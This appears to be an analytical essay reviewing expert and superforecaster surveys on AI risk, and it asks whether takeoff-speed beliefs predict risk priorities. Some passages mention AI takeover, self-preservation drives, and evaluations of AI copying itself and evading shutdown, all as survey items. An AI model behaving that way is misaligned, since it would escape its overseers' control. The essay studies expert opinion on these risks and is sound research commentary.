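The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked them to forecast several risks under different scenarios for AI progress. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe here means the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years.

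| Median expert forecast, 2026 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| AI-related catastrophe by 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk this century | about 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

Asking the same person for a forecast under both assumptions is close to the best design for this purpose, because a generally anxious temperament affects both answers and largely cancels out. The experts clearly connected rapid progress with greater danger, and both optimists and pessimists said this was because it leaves society less time to adapt. Seventeen of the 25 researchers in the 2025 interviews had raised the same concern.

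The figures also suggest that experts didn't expect faster progress to increase every danger in the same proportion. The risk of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, but losses from cybercrime in 2031 are only about one and a half times as high. The increase in those losses over the $21 billion lost in 2025 roughly doubles, from $25 billion in the slow scenario to $49 billion in the rapid one. This is only weak evidence against the equal-shares view, because one forecast is a probability and the other is a sum of money, and they cover different periods.

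The estimated risk of catastrophes unrelated to AI is about the same whether AI progress is rapid or slow. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the 2% chance of an AI-related catastrophe is about 30% of the total, so the total is nearly 7% and other causes again make up about 5%. These figures are rough, since the difference between two medians needn't be the median difference. AI's share of the total is therefore higher with rapid progress because the estimated risk from AI is higher. The estimates don't show how much of that risk comes from misaligned AI, misuse or war.

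A forecast about democracy comes closest to the power-concentration view. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian on the index that LEAP uses. The median expert expected about the same number in 2040 without assuming any scenario, but gave a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would also become authoritarian if progress was rapid. Panellists who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. This supports the power-concentration view only indirectly, because a country can become authoritarian without anyone using AI to seize lasting power.

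LEAP asked what might cause a smaller AI disaster, one that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance of such an event by 2050 at 62%. Panellists most often named AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks as the likely cause, followed by military systems. Fewer named transport accidents or deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute doesn't say whether that order changes with the pace of progress, and the causes of smaller disasters are a poor guide to what might end civilisation.

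LEAP's comparison also mixes takeoff speed with timelines, because "rapid progress" describes how capable AI will be by 2030. A panellist who expects human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a week later believes in an extremely fast takeoff, but would still choose the slow scenario for 2030.

The institute's published summaries don't compare the risk forecasts of panellists who expect rapid progress with those of other panellists. In April and May 2026 it asked panellists when they expected AGI and the rapid scenario, but *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) doesn't break down the answers by views on risk. The survey of November and December 2025 was meant to study how AI research might lead to an explosion in AI's abilities. Its highlights, in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, cover a programming benchmark, hiring, company valuations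 and data centres, but not risks to society.

The institute could make the comparison because it follows the same people over time. 264 experts and superforecasters answered both the first survey and the eighth.

### What the 23% figure measured

To sort panellists by whether they expect rapid progress, an analyst needs to know how likely each of them thinks it is. LEAP's first survey, in mid-2025, seemed to provide these estimates. According to the institute's report, the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario.

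The survey instead asked panellists to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid progress" at the end of 2030 as the best description of what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the problem, and the blogger titotal showed why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A forecast of how a panel will vote depends on both what AI does and how well the panel will judge it.

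Take a panellist who really does see a 23% chance of rapid progress, and who expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it even if it doesn't. The average vote for "rapid" is then

23% × 90% + 77% × 20% ≈ 36%.

That is the best answer because the institute scores forecasts by squared error. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the vote in the more likely case. Panellists with the same belief about AI could therefore answer 20%, 23% or 36%, depending on how they read the question and how the institute scores forecasts.

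If panellists had those expectations of one another and answered exactly as asked, their average answer of 23% would imply that they saw about a 4% chance of rapid progress (4% × 90% + 96% × 20% ≈ 23%). If they trusted the panel to be unanimous and right, the same answer would imply a 23% chance. Many may have ignored the wording and given their own probability, as one superforecaster on the panel admitted doing.

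In late 2025 the institute corrected the sentence in its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The research team defended the question, arguing that people can count votes in 2030 but have no objective way to score a forecast of "rapid progress". It also said that the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings. titotal accepted both points but thought that LEAP should also ask for the plain probability, because nobody can now tell which question people were answering.

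The correction makes the 23% question a bad way to separate believers in rapid progress from sceptics, because two panellists who agree completely about AI could be put in different groups if one trusts the panel more. It doesn't affect the 2026 risk forecasts, which panellists made by assuming a scenario, however unlikely they thought it was.

### A cluster that looks like the single-system view

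*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) does not clearly establish a link between takeoff and risk, though it may seem to at first. The study collected ratings of 47 possible features of the future, including takeoff speeds, how widely AI spreads and which kind of risk dominates. It received 79 responses on how likely each feature was and 42 on how much it would affect society and security. Respondents ranged from researchers at AI companies to defence analysts and members of online forums. An open call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, told people to skip anything they were unsure about, and its author admitted in the comments that the survey was "rather ambiguous".

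| Average score out of 100, 2022 | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff (minutes to days) | 45 | 88 |
| Moderate takeoff, unexpected and uncontrolled | 55 | 60 |
| Moderate takeoff, driven by competition | 55 | 50 |
| Slow takeoff (decades or longer) | 33 | 20 |
| AI confined to one laboratory or programme | 38 | 75 |
| AI shared among leading companies in several countries | 66 | 56 |
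| AI available to everyone | 49 | 40 |
| Misuse is the dominant risk | 62 | 71 |
| AI failures, including misalignment, are the dominant risk | 74 | 68 |
| Structural risk is dominant | 61 | 58 |

Respondents rated each item separately, using bands from "very unlikely" (5–20%) to "very likely" (80–95%), according to the survey form's *Instructions*. The likelihoods of the four takeoff speeds therefore don't have to total 100%, and they add up to 188%. A fast takeoff had the highest impact score of all 47 features. The low score for a slow takeoff partly reflects its definition, which allowed for a long period with little AI progress.

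A network analysis in the paper sorts the features into two groups. One contains fast takeoff, AI confined to a single project, power-seeking AI, an arms race and the arrival of advanced AI within 20 years. The other contains AI spread across many companies or the public, international cooperation and the arrival of advanced AI after more than 40 years. At first glance, this suggests that people who expect a fast takeoff also expect one dominant, power-seeking system, as the single-system view predicts.

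The grouping probably reveals nothing about individual people. Kilian and colleagues calculated correlations between broad topics from average scores, and some were above 0.99, which is far too high for the separate opinions of dozens of people answering ambiguous questions. They also don't say that they formed the two groups of features by comparing respondents. Their published averages suggest that the groups instead reflect whether a feature scored higher for impact or for likelihood. Of the 33 grouped features that can be matched to a published score, all those in the group with fast takeoff have a higher average for impact, and all those in the other group have a higher average for likelihood.

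Correlating averages would produce this pattern. Suppose each feature had only two numbers, its average impact and its average likelihood. These are 88 and 45 for fast takeoff, and 75 and 38 for AI confined to one project. Likelihood is lower than impact in both cases, so the correlation between the two features is +1. For AI shared among leading companies, likelihood is higher than impact (66 versus 56), so its correlation with fast takeoff is −1. The analysis must have used more numbers than this, because the reported coefficients aren't all +1 or −1, but the result looks much the same. Fast takeoff and power-seeking AI seem to belong together because respondents, on average, scored both higher for impact than for likelihood.

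The paper's method of combining features into scenarios can't reveal a link either. It averages the two features' likelihood scores, so a fast takeoff together with AI confined to one project gets 41.5. That is higher than the 38 for AI confined to one project whatever the takeoff speed, although two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is on its own. The pair would also get 41.5 whether the same people or entirely different people expected a fast takeoff and a single project. The 79 original likelihood forms could show whether the two groups overlapped, if the authors still have them.

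## Whether AI timelines predict priorities among safety leaders

A survey from February 2026 comes closest to comparing people's expectations about AI with the risks they want to prioritise. Its respondents attended the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for people who work on preventing human extinction and similar catastrophes. Those who expected human-level AI soonest leaned towards putting more effort into reducing the risk from misaligned AI, and those who expected it later leaned towards less. The organisers asked when AI would arrive, not how fast it would advance afterwards, so the result doesn't directly support the common assumption about takeoff.

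### Who answered and what they expected

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a non-profit that runs events for the effective altruism movement, holds the summit. The organisers described the 2026 attendees as leaders and key thinkers in AI safety and existential risk. They published the answers of the 59 respondents who agreed to share them, and acknowledged that this selection added further bias.

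The published results don't explain how the organisers chose the guests, but CEA's announcement of an earlier summit, *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, gives some idea. That event was invitation-only and had room for about 160 people. A committee of eight advisers chose some of the guests, and about 25 other people recommended more, especially lesser-known people. CEA said it wasn't trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. If the 2026 summit was similar, the 59 were a little over a third of the attendees, and not all of them were leaders.

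| Answers in February 2026 | Median | Middle half | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |
| Year by which AGI has a 50% chance of existing | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Year by which AGI has a 25% chance of existing (48 answers) | 2030 | 2028–2031 | 2026–2040 |

The mean for the first question was 34%, well above the median, because nine people answered 70% or more. The question didn't mention AI, and one respondent was thinking largely of dangers like nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Respondents also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One didn't count a future in which human preferences still have a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer exist. Another put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make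 the future bad. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have given very different numbers.

AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. Respondents were to consider whether the jobs could be automated, not whether employers would automate them.

The three-year gap between the median dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI shows only how unsure people are about when AGI will arrive. It doesn't measure takeoff speed, because both dates are for the arrival of the same AI.

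### Earlier dates and higher risk

Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher chance of extinction or disempowerment. The correlation between expected AGI date and estimated risk was −0.25, which the organisers called weak. With only 59 respondents, it might be due to chance.

Because correlations stop at −1 and +1, the errors around them are lopsided. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale so that the errors become roughly bell-shaped, with a size that depends only on the number of people. The 95% interval then takes four steps:

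1. Transform the correlation: z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = ½ ln(0.75/1.25) ≈ −0.255.
2. Find the standard error: 1/√(59 − 3) ≈ 0.134.
3. Go 1.96 standard errors either way: −0.255 ± 0.262, or about −0.517 to +0.007.
4. Turn both ends back into correlations with r = (e^(2z) − 1)/(e^(2z) + 1), which gives about −0.48 to +0.01.

The data are therefore consistent with a fairly strong link, a very weak one or, just barely, none. If there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 6% of the time. Both results assume the 59 were a random sample from a larger group, which they weren't.

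Even if the correlation is exactly −0.25, people's expected AGI dates account for only about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates (0.25² ≈ 0.06). If those dates have a standard deviation of about four years, as the spread of the middle half suggests, someone who expects AGI five years later than a colleague would on average put the risk 7 or 8 percentage points lower.

The 2100 deadline probably explains little of this. If someone expects AGI in 2045, there are still 55 years before the deadline in which it could cause a disaster. The thirty-year limit on the 2023 AI Impacts ratings left much less time.

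The correlation also concerns total risk, and says nothing about which risk people feared.

### Which risks should get more effort

Respondents said whether the existential-risk community should devote more or fewer resources "on the current margin" to each of several risks and fields of work. The scale ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more).

| Where resources would go | Mean score, February 2026 |
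|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state | +0.78 |
| Better futures (making the long-run future good, beyond avoiding catastrophe) | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more or much more effort on human takeover. The mean score for misaligned AI, which the organisers found perhaps the most surprising result for such an audience, was −0.14, very close to zero. If eight people had each answered one step higher, the mean would have been exactly zero.

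These respondents were saying how the community's current priorities should change, so the negative score doesn't mean they considered a misaligned takeover unlikely. One respondent thought all the issues deserved much more support and so based the answers on which were most neglected. Another favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might understand the threat more easily. A third wanted the community to give less attention to AI-enabled bioterrorism because national security agencies would probably deal with it, whereas authoritarian rule might come from those agencies. None of the comments the organisers published on priorities mentions takeoff speed.

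Some respondents who feared misaligned AI may also have expressed that fear elsewhere. One wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI development, and would have given it "much more". In another question, 58 people each picked up to three of 14 sub-fields as most needing significantly more resources. They most often picked advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research ranked tenth, with 15%, or about nine people. A respondent who thinks of "misaligned AI takeover" as a job for technical researchers might give that category a low rating and still want much more political work to prevent a takeover.

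### The split by expected AGI date

The organisers split respondents by whether they gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving in 2032 or earlier. Those who did leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI. Those who didn't leaned substantially towards fewer, and they accounted for almost all of the negative average.

They report the direction of each group's answers but no figures, though their other results limit what the figures could be. The median date was 2033, so at most 29 of the 59 people answered 2032 or earlier. The lower quartile was 2031, so at least 15 did. The later group therefore had between 30 and 44 members. If the earlier group's total was above zero, the later group's total must have been below −8, so its mean was below −0.18 if it had 44 members and below −0.27 if it had 30.

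Suppose the earlier group had 25 people who averaged +0.2. Their scores would total +5, so the other 34 people's scores must total −13 and average −0.38, a gap of about 0.6 points. If individual scores had a standard deviation of about one point, chance could easily produce a gap of up to half a point between groups of this size, so a gap of 0.6 would be only suggestive.

The organisers also don't say whether they fixed the 2032 cut-off before seeing the answers. They used the split to examine an average that had surprised them, which suggests that they chose it afterwards. The cut-off is a natural one because it divides the group as evenly as possible while keeping everyone at the median out of the earlier group. But the dates ran from 2027 to 2045, and an analyst who can try several cut-offs on several risks will probably find a striking difference somewhere. Correlating each person's AGI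 date with their score for misaligned AI would avoid this problem because it needs no cut-off.

### Why the split doesn't test the takeoff hypothesis

If people who expect AGI soon also expect a fast takeoff, the single-system view predicts this split. But the survey had no question about takeoff speed, so we don't know whether the respondents who expected AGI sooner also expected a faster takeoff.

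Even a substantial correlation between the two beliefs would leave the matter open. Suppose that expecting AGI sooner has a correlation of a with wanting more effort on misaligned AI, and a correlation of b with expecting a fast takeoff. The correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and wanting more effort on misaligned AI can then lie anywhere in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, this is 0.2 ± 0.79, or from −0.59 to +0.99. Believers in a fast takeoff could therefore want much more effort on misaligned AI than others do, or considerably less. The link is certain to be positive only if a² + b² is greater than 1, for example if both correlations are above about 0.71, which opinion surveys seldom find.

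However, the timeline answers may partly reflect beliefs about takeoff, because the definition of AGI included manual jobs. Several respondents said this made their dates later, and one said they would have answered one to three years earlier if the question had covered only computer work. The cut-off between the earlier and later groups was just below the median, so a delay of that length could easily put someone in the later group.

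The delay between AI that can do office work and robots that can do physical work depends partly on takeoff speed. Suppose two people both expect AI to match office workers in 2030. One expects an intelligence explosion to solve robotics within a year and answers 2031. The other expects ordinary progress in robotics and answers 2035. The organisers would put them in different groups, even though they disagree only about what happens after 2030. The earlier group may therefore contain more believers in a fast takeoff than it would have if the survey had asked only about office work. How many more is unknown, because the survey had no separate question about office work.

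Timelines can also change priorities directly, even among people who agree about takeoff speed and how much of the danger comes from misaligned AI. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 may think that any work on misalignment has to start now, while someone who expects it in 2040 may think that companies will do much of the necessary work over the next decade, or that today's research will be obsolete by then. The opposite inference is also reasonable, since basic research has more time to produce useful results if AGI comes late. The split suggests that the first kind of reasoning was more common at the summit, if timelines influenced the answers at all.

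The "misaligned AI takeover" category also combines takeover by one system with takeover by many, so the results might not show a shift in concern between the two.

Comparing the two groups' scores for human takeover would help test the power-concentration view, but the organisers describe a split by date only for misaligned AI. The high overall score for human takeover doesn't help, because the nearly three quarters of respondents who wanted more work on it must have included many people from the later group.

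### Objections to the survey

After the organisers published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, one critic objected that they had selected guests who already shared an outlook. The critic estimated that this outlook represented about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. An organiser replied that some shared outlook was fair for an event about existential risk.

A second critic thought this missed the point because several other schools of thought also care about existential risk, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the movement to pause AI, academic machine learning, researchers who study many interacting AI systems and social institutions, and people around Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of those five had decent representation. The second critic cared more about whether the organisers had invited each school's strongest opponents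 of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would do neither very well nor very badly by that standard.

This matters for the link between beliefs and priorities as well as for the averages. If schools of thought differ in both their takeoff beliefs and the risks they put first, the link will show up mainly in comparisons between schools, so a survey of people from one or two schools could miss it.

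Selection probably narrowed the range of timelines too. As another commenter pointed out, someone who thinks AGI is far away has less reason to become a leader in AI safety. Half of the respondents gave dates between 2031 and 2036. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the middle half of the median dates for full automation ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, according to a commenter who read them off a chart. The split at 2032 therefore compares people who expect AGI soon with people who expect it slightly later.

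The first critic also thought the organisers had influenced the result on human takeover. Attendees could read each other's memos before the summit, and the organisers' reading list included several widely read memos in which prominent people argued for giving human takeover more priority. The critic said that telling people to read such memos, then polling them and reporting that leaders agree, mostly amplifies views that are already influential.

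The organiser accepted that some talks and popular memos had stressed human takeover, and that some people had read those memos before answering. But the organisers had soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes. Memos about the risks of aligned AI, which include human takeover, did very well in the voting, while some that the organisers had highlighted from the start did less well. The organiser also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though they did not have full data on this, and believed many had considered the questions long before. The organiser's overall impression from the survey was that views varied widely.

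The votes show that attendees liked the memos, but they don't settle the argument, because a memo that rises in a ranking also gets more readers. If the organisers recorded when each person answered, they could compare early answers with late ones. Any influence of the memos on answers is also a bigger problem for the +0.78 than for the split on misaligned AI, which wouldn't change if the memos shifted everyone's answers equally.

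The critic's other objection was that "on the current margin" is ambiguous. Some respondents may have imagined a growing budget and asked for more work on every risk, while others may have imagined a fixed budget, in which consistency requires asking for less work on some risks in order to do more on others. The organiser's reply didn't address this. A fixed budget would have been a natural reading for many attendees, since their memos broadly agreed that AI safety is short of talented people rather than money, and a researcher who moves to one problem has to leave another.

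This ambiguity could explain the entire negative score. Suppose all 59 respondents held identical views, and gave misaligned AI +1 if they imagined a growing budget and −1 if they imagined a fixed one. If 43% imagined a growing budget and 57% a fixed one, the mean would be 0.43 − 0.57 = −0.14, which is the published figure. The ambiguity could also explain the split by expected AGI date, but only if people who expected AGI soon were more likely to imagine a growing budget. That is possible, since they have more reason to think the whole field should expand quickly.

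## Other beliefs and backgrounds that may explain risk priorities

Researchers' jobs may explain their priorities better than their takeoff beliefs do. Someone who trains AI systems hears mostly about what can go wrong in training, while someone who advises governments hears about wars and dictators. A researcher's employer, idea of what AI is, or general outlook on how quickly the world changes could also matter. If any of these factors might also affect takeoff beliefs, then takeoff beliefs and priorities could be correlated even if neither influenced the other.

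### Technical and governance researchers

In the 2020 survey, people in policy put slightly more weight on war and misuse, while technical people put slightly more on AI that optimises for the wrong thing. Astral Codex Ten puts the difference at roughly 10% versus 15%, but the graphs it took these figures from were hard to read.

This 5-point gap is small compared with the disagreement among respondents. If half of the 75 did technical work and the shares had a standard deviation of 16 points, each group's average would be 2.5 points from the overall average, and occupation would account for only about 2% of the variation (2.5²/16²). The standard error of the gap would be 16 × √(1/37 + 1/38), or about 3.7 points, so chance would produce a gap of 5 points or more about 18% of the time. The same lean appeared in several scenarios, which makes it a little more believable, but these aren't independent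 pieces of evidence because the shares have to add up to 100%.

Occupation therefore explained very little of the disagreement in 2020. Takeoff beliefs could explain some of the rest, but so could many other things.

### Differences between employers

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. They worked at places like MIRI, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute and Open Philanthropy. Bensinger asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been, for each of two reasons:

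1. Humanity doesn't do enough technical AI safety research.
2. AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended.

The median answers in 2021 were 20% and 30%. Answers to the second question differed greatly by employer:

| Employer, 2021 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI (5 people) | 70% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| All named employers except MIRI | 26% | 28% |
| No employer given | 35% | 45% |

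Bensinger charted technical and strategy researchers separately but gave few figures for them. Among 19 people from the main research organisations, 11 answered above 10% to the first question, including 10 of the 15 technical researchers. The other was one of the four people who did only strategy work, a group far too small to show a difference.

The survey didn't ask about takeoff speed, so the high MIRI figures have several possible explanations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has long argued that a fast takeoff is likely, and his colleagues may share that view. MIRI may also attract people who think alignment is very hard, or its staff may persuade one another. The survey also left out war and didn't ask about misuse separately, so it can't show how respondents divided the risk among scenarios.

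The mix of employers can change a survey's headline result. Only one of the 43 people who named an employer in the 2020 survey worked at MIRI, compared with 5 of 27 in 2021. This may partly explain why the median total risk was 10% in 2020, while the median for a narrower risk was 30% a year later. It doesn't fully explain the difference, because the 2021 median was still 26% after excluding MIRI employees and people who named no employer. The 2020 form also offered fourteen possible answers below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

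The difference between a person's two answers is more useful for understanding priorities. One respondent in 2021 saw a 50% chance of disaster from AI that doesn't do what its deployers intended, but only a 20% chance from too little technical research. This person thought work on deployment was very important but didn't count it as technical research. Another answered 90% and 20%, because they thought avoiding disaster would take a much broader effort. People who fear misaligned AI equally can therefore disagree about what work to fund, and neither of these two respondents mentioned takeoff.

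### AI as a tool or an agent

Researchers may also disagree about what kind of thing advanced AI will be. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, February 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers. Of the 111 who replied, about 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded the study.

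Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| 2. Some AIs may have welfare that we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| 3. Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| 4. Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
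| 5. People generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| 6. We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| 7. Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| 8. Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| 9. Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

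The safety researchers stand out, but there were very few of them, probably seven, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh.

Field found two clusters of beliefs. In the "controllable tool" cluster, people who agreed with one of statements 4, 5 and 6 tended to agree with the others and to want AGI built sooner. The "uncontrollable agent" cluster links statements 7 and 9. In the diagram of these clusters, a line joins two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25 and the p-value is below 0.05, meaning chance would produce a correlation that strong less than 5% of the time.

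The nine statements make 36 pairs. Adding the survey's questions about when people wanted AGI and how well they knew eight technical concepts brings the total to 153. With that many pairs, some will pass such a test by chance. If none of the answers were related, about eight pairs would have a p-value below 0.05. The 0.25 threshold is stricter, and with 111 respondents only about one pair would pass it by chance. One of the lines might be a fluke, but chance is unlikely to have produced the whole pattern.

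However, the clusters don't show that there are two separate camps. Suppose researchers are spread evenly along a single scale from unworried to worried, and that statements 4, 5 and 6 appeal to the unworried end and statements 7 and 9 to the worried end. Answers would then correlate positively within each set and negatively between the sets. If the diagram shows only positive correlations, as the rule is literally worded, it would contain two clusters even though most researchers were in the middle.

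None of the nine statements concerns takeoff speed. Statement 1 is about timelines, and the question about AGI dates asked when people *wanted* it built, not when they expected it. Respondents also didn't rank the risks against one another. Still, seeing AI as a tool gives people a clear reason to prioritize different risks. Someone who thinks AI will never have goals of its own should consider misaligned takeover a tiny share of the risk, however long takeoff lasts, and worry instead about what people do with AI. One respondent wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", not evil AI. Another considered it a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI rather than from slow, accumulating harm to society. Field selected these comments, so they don't show how common such views were.

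### An eight-week argument about AI risk

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the most thorough attempt to find out why people disagree about AI risk. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents investigate their disagreement together. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 worried and 11 sceptical participants in April and May 2023. The worried group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, while nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. After eight weeks of reading, forecasting and video calls, the worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%.

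The participants looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and nearly all of these would have an answer by 2030. The best one was whether evaluators would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The calculation for a typical pair of opponents shows how little even this would help:

- They began 22.7 points apart, at 0.2% and 22.9%.
- If evaluators found those abilities, the two would be 30.3 points apart, because the worried participant would become more worried and the sceptic would hardly move.
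- If evaluators didn't find them, the gap would shrink to 19.2 points.
- Combining the pair's forecasts gives about a 22% chance that evaluators would find them, so the expected gap is 22% × 30.3 + 78% × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

The answer would therefore remove about one point of disagreement. On the study's own measure, which uses logarithms of the probabilities, that is a reduction of 5.35%. Questions about the speed of progress did worse:

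| Event | Worried group's median forecast, 2023 | Sceptics' median forecast, 2023 | Expected change in a typical pair's disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous abilities by 2030 | 25% | 1% | −5.35% |
| The computing power needed for a top benchmark result falls 100-fold in a month by 2030 | 15% | 2% | −1.43% |
| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI by 2030 | 10% | 2% | −1.58% |
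| The world economy grows more than 15% in one year by 2070 | 43% | 2% | +5.34% |

Rosenberg and colleagues say that any single near-term question could explain about 5–10% of the disagreement. The upper end comes from a different measure, which is how much each participant expected to learn from the question most useful to them.

The last row shows that people can disagree about what rapid progress would mean as well as how likely it is. Of the 22 participants in 2023, ten thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely and four saw no effect. One worried participant thought economically useful AI and dangerous AI have a lot in common. Another participant pointed out that the question excluded anything produced by AI outside human control, so growth that fast would show that people had learned to control very powerful systems. The question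 doesn't clearly separate fast takeoff from slow, because even Christiano's slow takeoff would pass the 15% mark.

Across all 22 participants, growth forecasts and risk estimates had a correlation of 0.72. This is not strong evidence that expecting fast change makes people worry, because the organisers recruited people from the two extremes of opinion about risk. Any belief on which these groups differ will correlate with risk estimates in the combined sample.

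### A disagreement that 2030 won't settle

These small percentages measure how much people expected the answers to reduce disagreement, not how much of that disagreement each belief caused, so they don't show that takeoff beliefs matter little. A question that both sides expect to come out the same way scores low even if a surprise would change everyone's mind. Most of the questions also ended in 2030, and people can disagree about a takeoff that starts much later.

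The longer-term forecasts suggest that the two groups did disagree about takeoff. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Rosenberg and colleagues list how long it will take AI to far surpass humans in all relevant domains as one of the main sources of disagreement.

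However, forecasts of when displacement will happen aren't forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive. Some sceptics expected AI to remain poor at physical work, or expected people to choose not to deploy it widely. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's March 2024 summary, leaves the sceptics' timelines for superintelligence an open question.

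The two groups also divided the danger very differently in 2023:

| Median chance of human extinction by 2100, 2023 | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes it intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes it unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People cause it by misusing AI | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| Misuse as a share of the three | about 3% | about 50% |

The shares are rough because they come from adding medians. This is still one of the few results that connect something like takeoff beliefs with each scenario's share of the risk rather than total risk. The group that expected AI to go quickly from powerful to dominant attributed nearly all the extinction risk to AI itself, while the group that expected a long delay attributed about half to misuse. The single-system view predicts a difference in this direction, though "AI" in the first two rows could mean one system or many.

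Something other than takeoff beliefs may cause the difference in risk priorities. The sceptics also doubted that AI would develop goals that give it a reason to kill people, and this doubt lowers the share of risk they assign to AI acting by itself at any takeoff speed. Field's "controllable tool" cluster includes much the same belief.

The groups also had different outlooks on the world. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly and that long chains of argument about the future are usually wrong. The worried group gave more weight to such arguments and noted that less intelligent species have often died out after humans arrived. Someone who assumes that change is slow will probably expect a slow takeoff and also doubt that AI could wipe out humanity this century, so these two beliefs can occur together without either causing the other.

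Moral values are a less likely explanation. *Why They Disagree* (2025) analyzed what leading AI optimists and pessimists said on a popular podcast and found that they disagree mainly about causes and predictions, not about right and wrong.

The institute has published the collaboration's code and forecasts, along with each participant's alias and group. An analyst could check whether people *within* each group who expected faster progress were more worried. But with 11 people in a group, only a correlation stronger than about 0.6 would be distinguishable from chance.

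### Whether jobs shape beliefs or beliefs shape jobs

Occupation could produce a link between takeoff beliefs and priorities in more than one way. Imagine 50 technical and 50 governance researchers who say which risk they put first:

| Put misaligned takeover first | Expect a fast takeoff | Expect a slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Technical researchers | 32 of 40 (80%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| Governance researchers | 3 of 10 (30%) | 12 of 40 (30%) |
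| Everyone | 35 of 50 (70%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

Across the whole sample, respondents who expect a fast takeoff are 30 percentage points more likely to put misaligned takeover first, but this difference disappears among respondents with the same kind of job.

If technical work leads people both to expect a fast takeoff and to fear misaligned AI, the 30-point gap is misleading, because changing a researcher's mind about takeoff would not change their priorities. But if expecting a fast takeoff leads people to choose technical jobs, where colleagues then persuade them to put misaligned AI first, the gap is a real effect of takeoff beliefs. The table would look the same in both cases. In the second case, an analyst who compared only people with the same job would miss this effect. The divide between company researchers and academics in the 2025 interviews is ambiguous in the same way.

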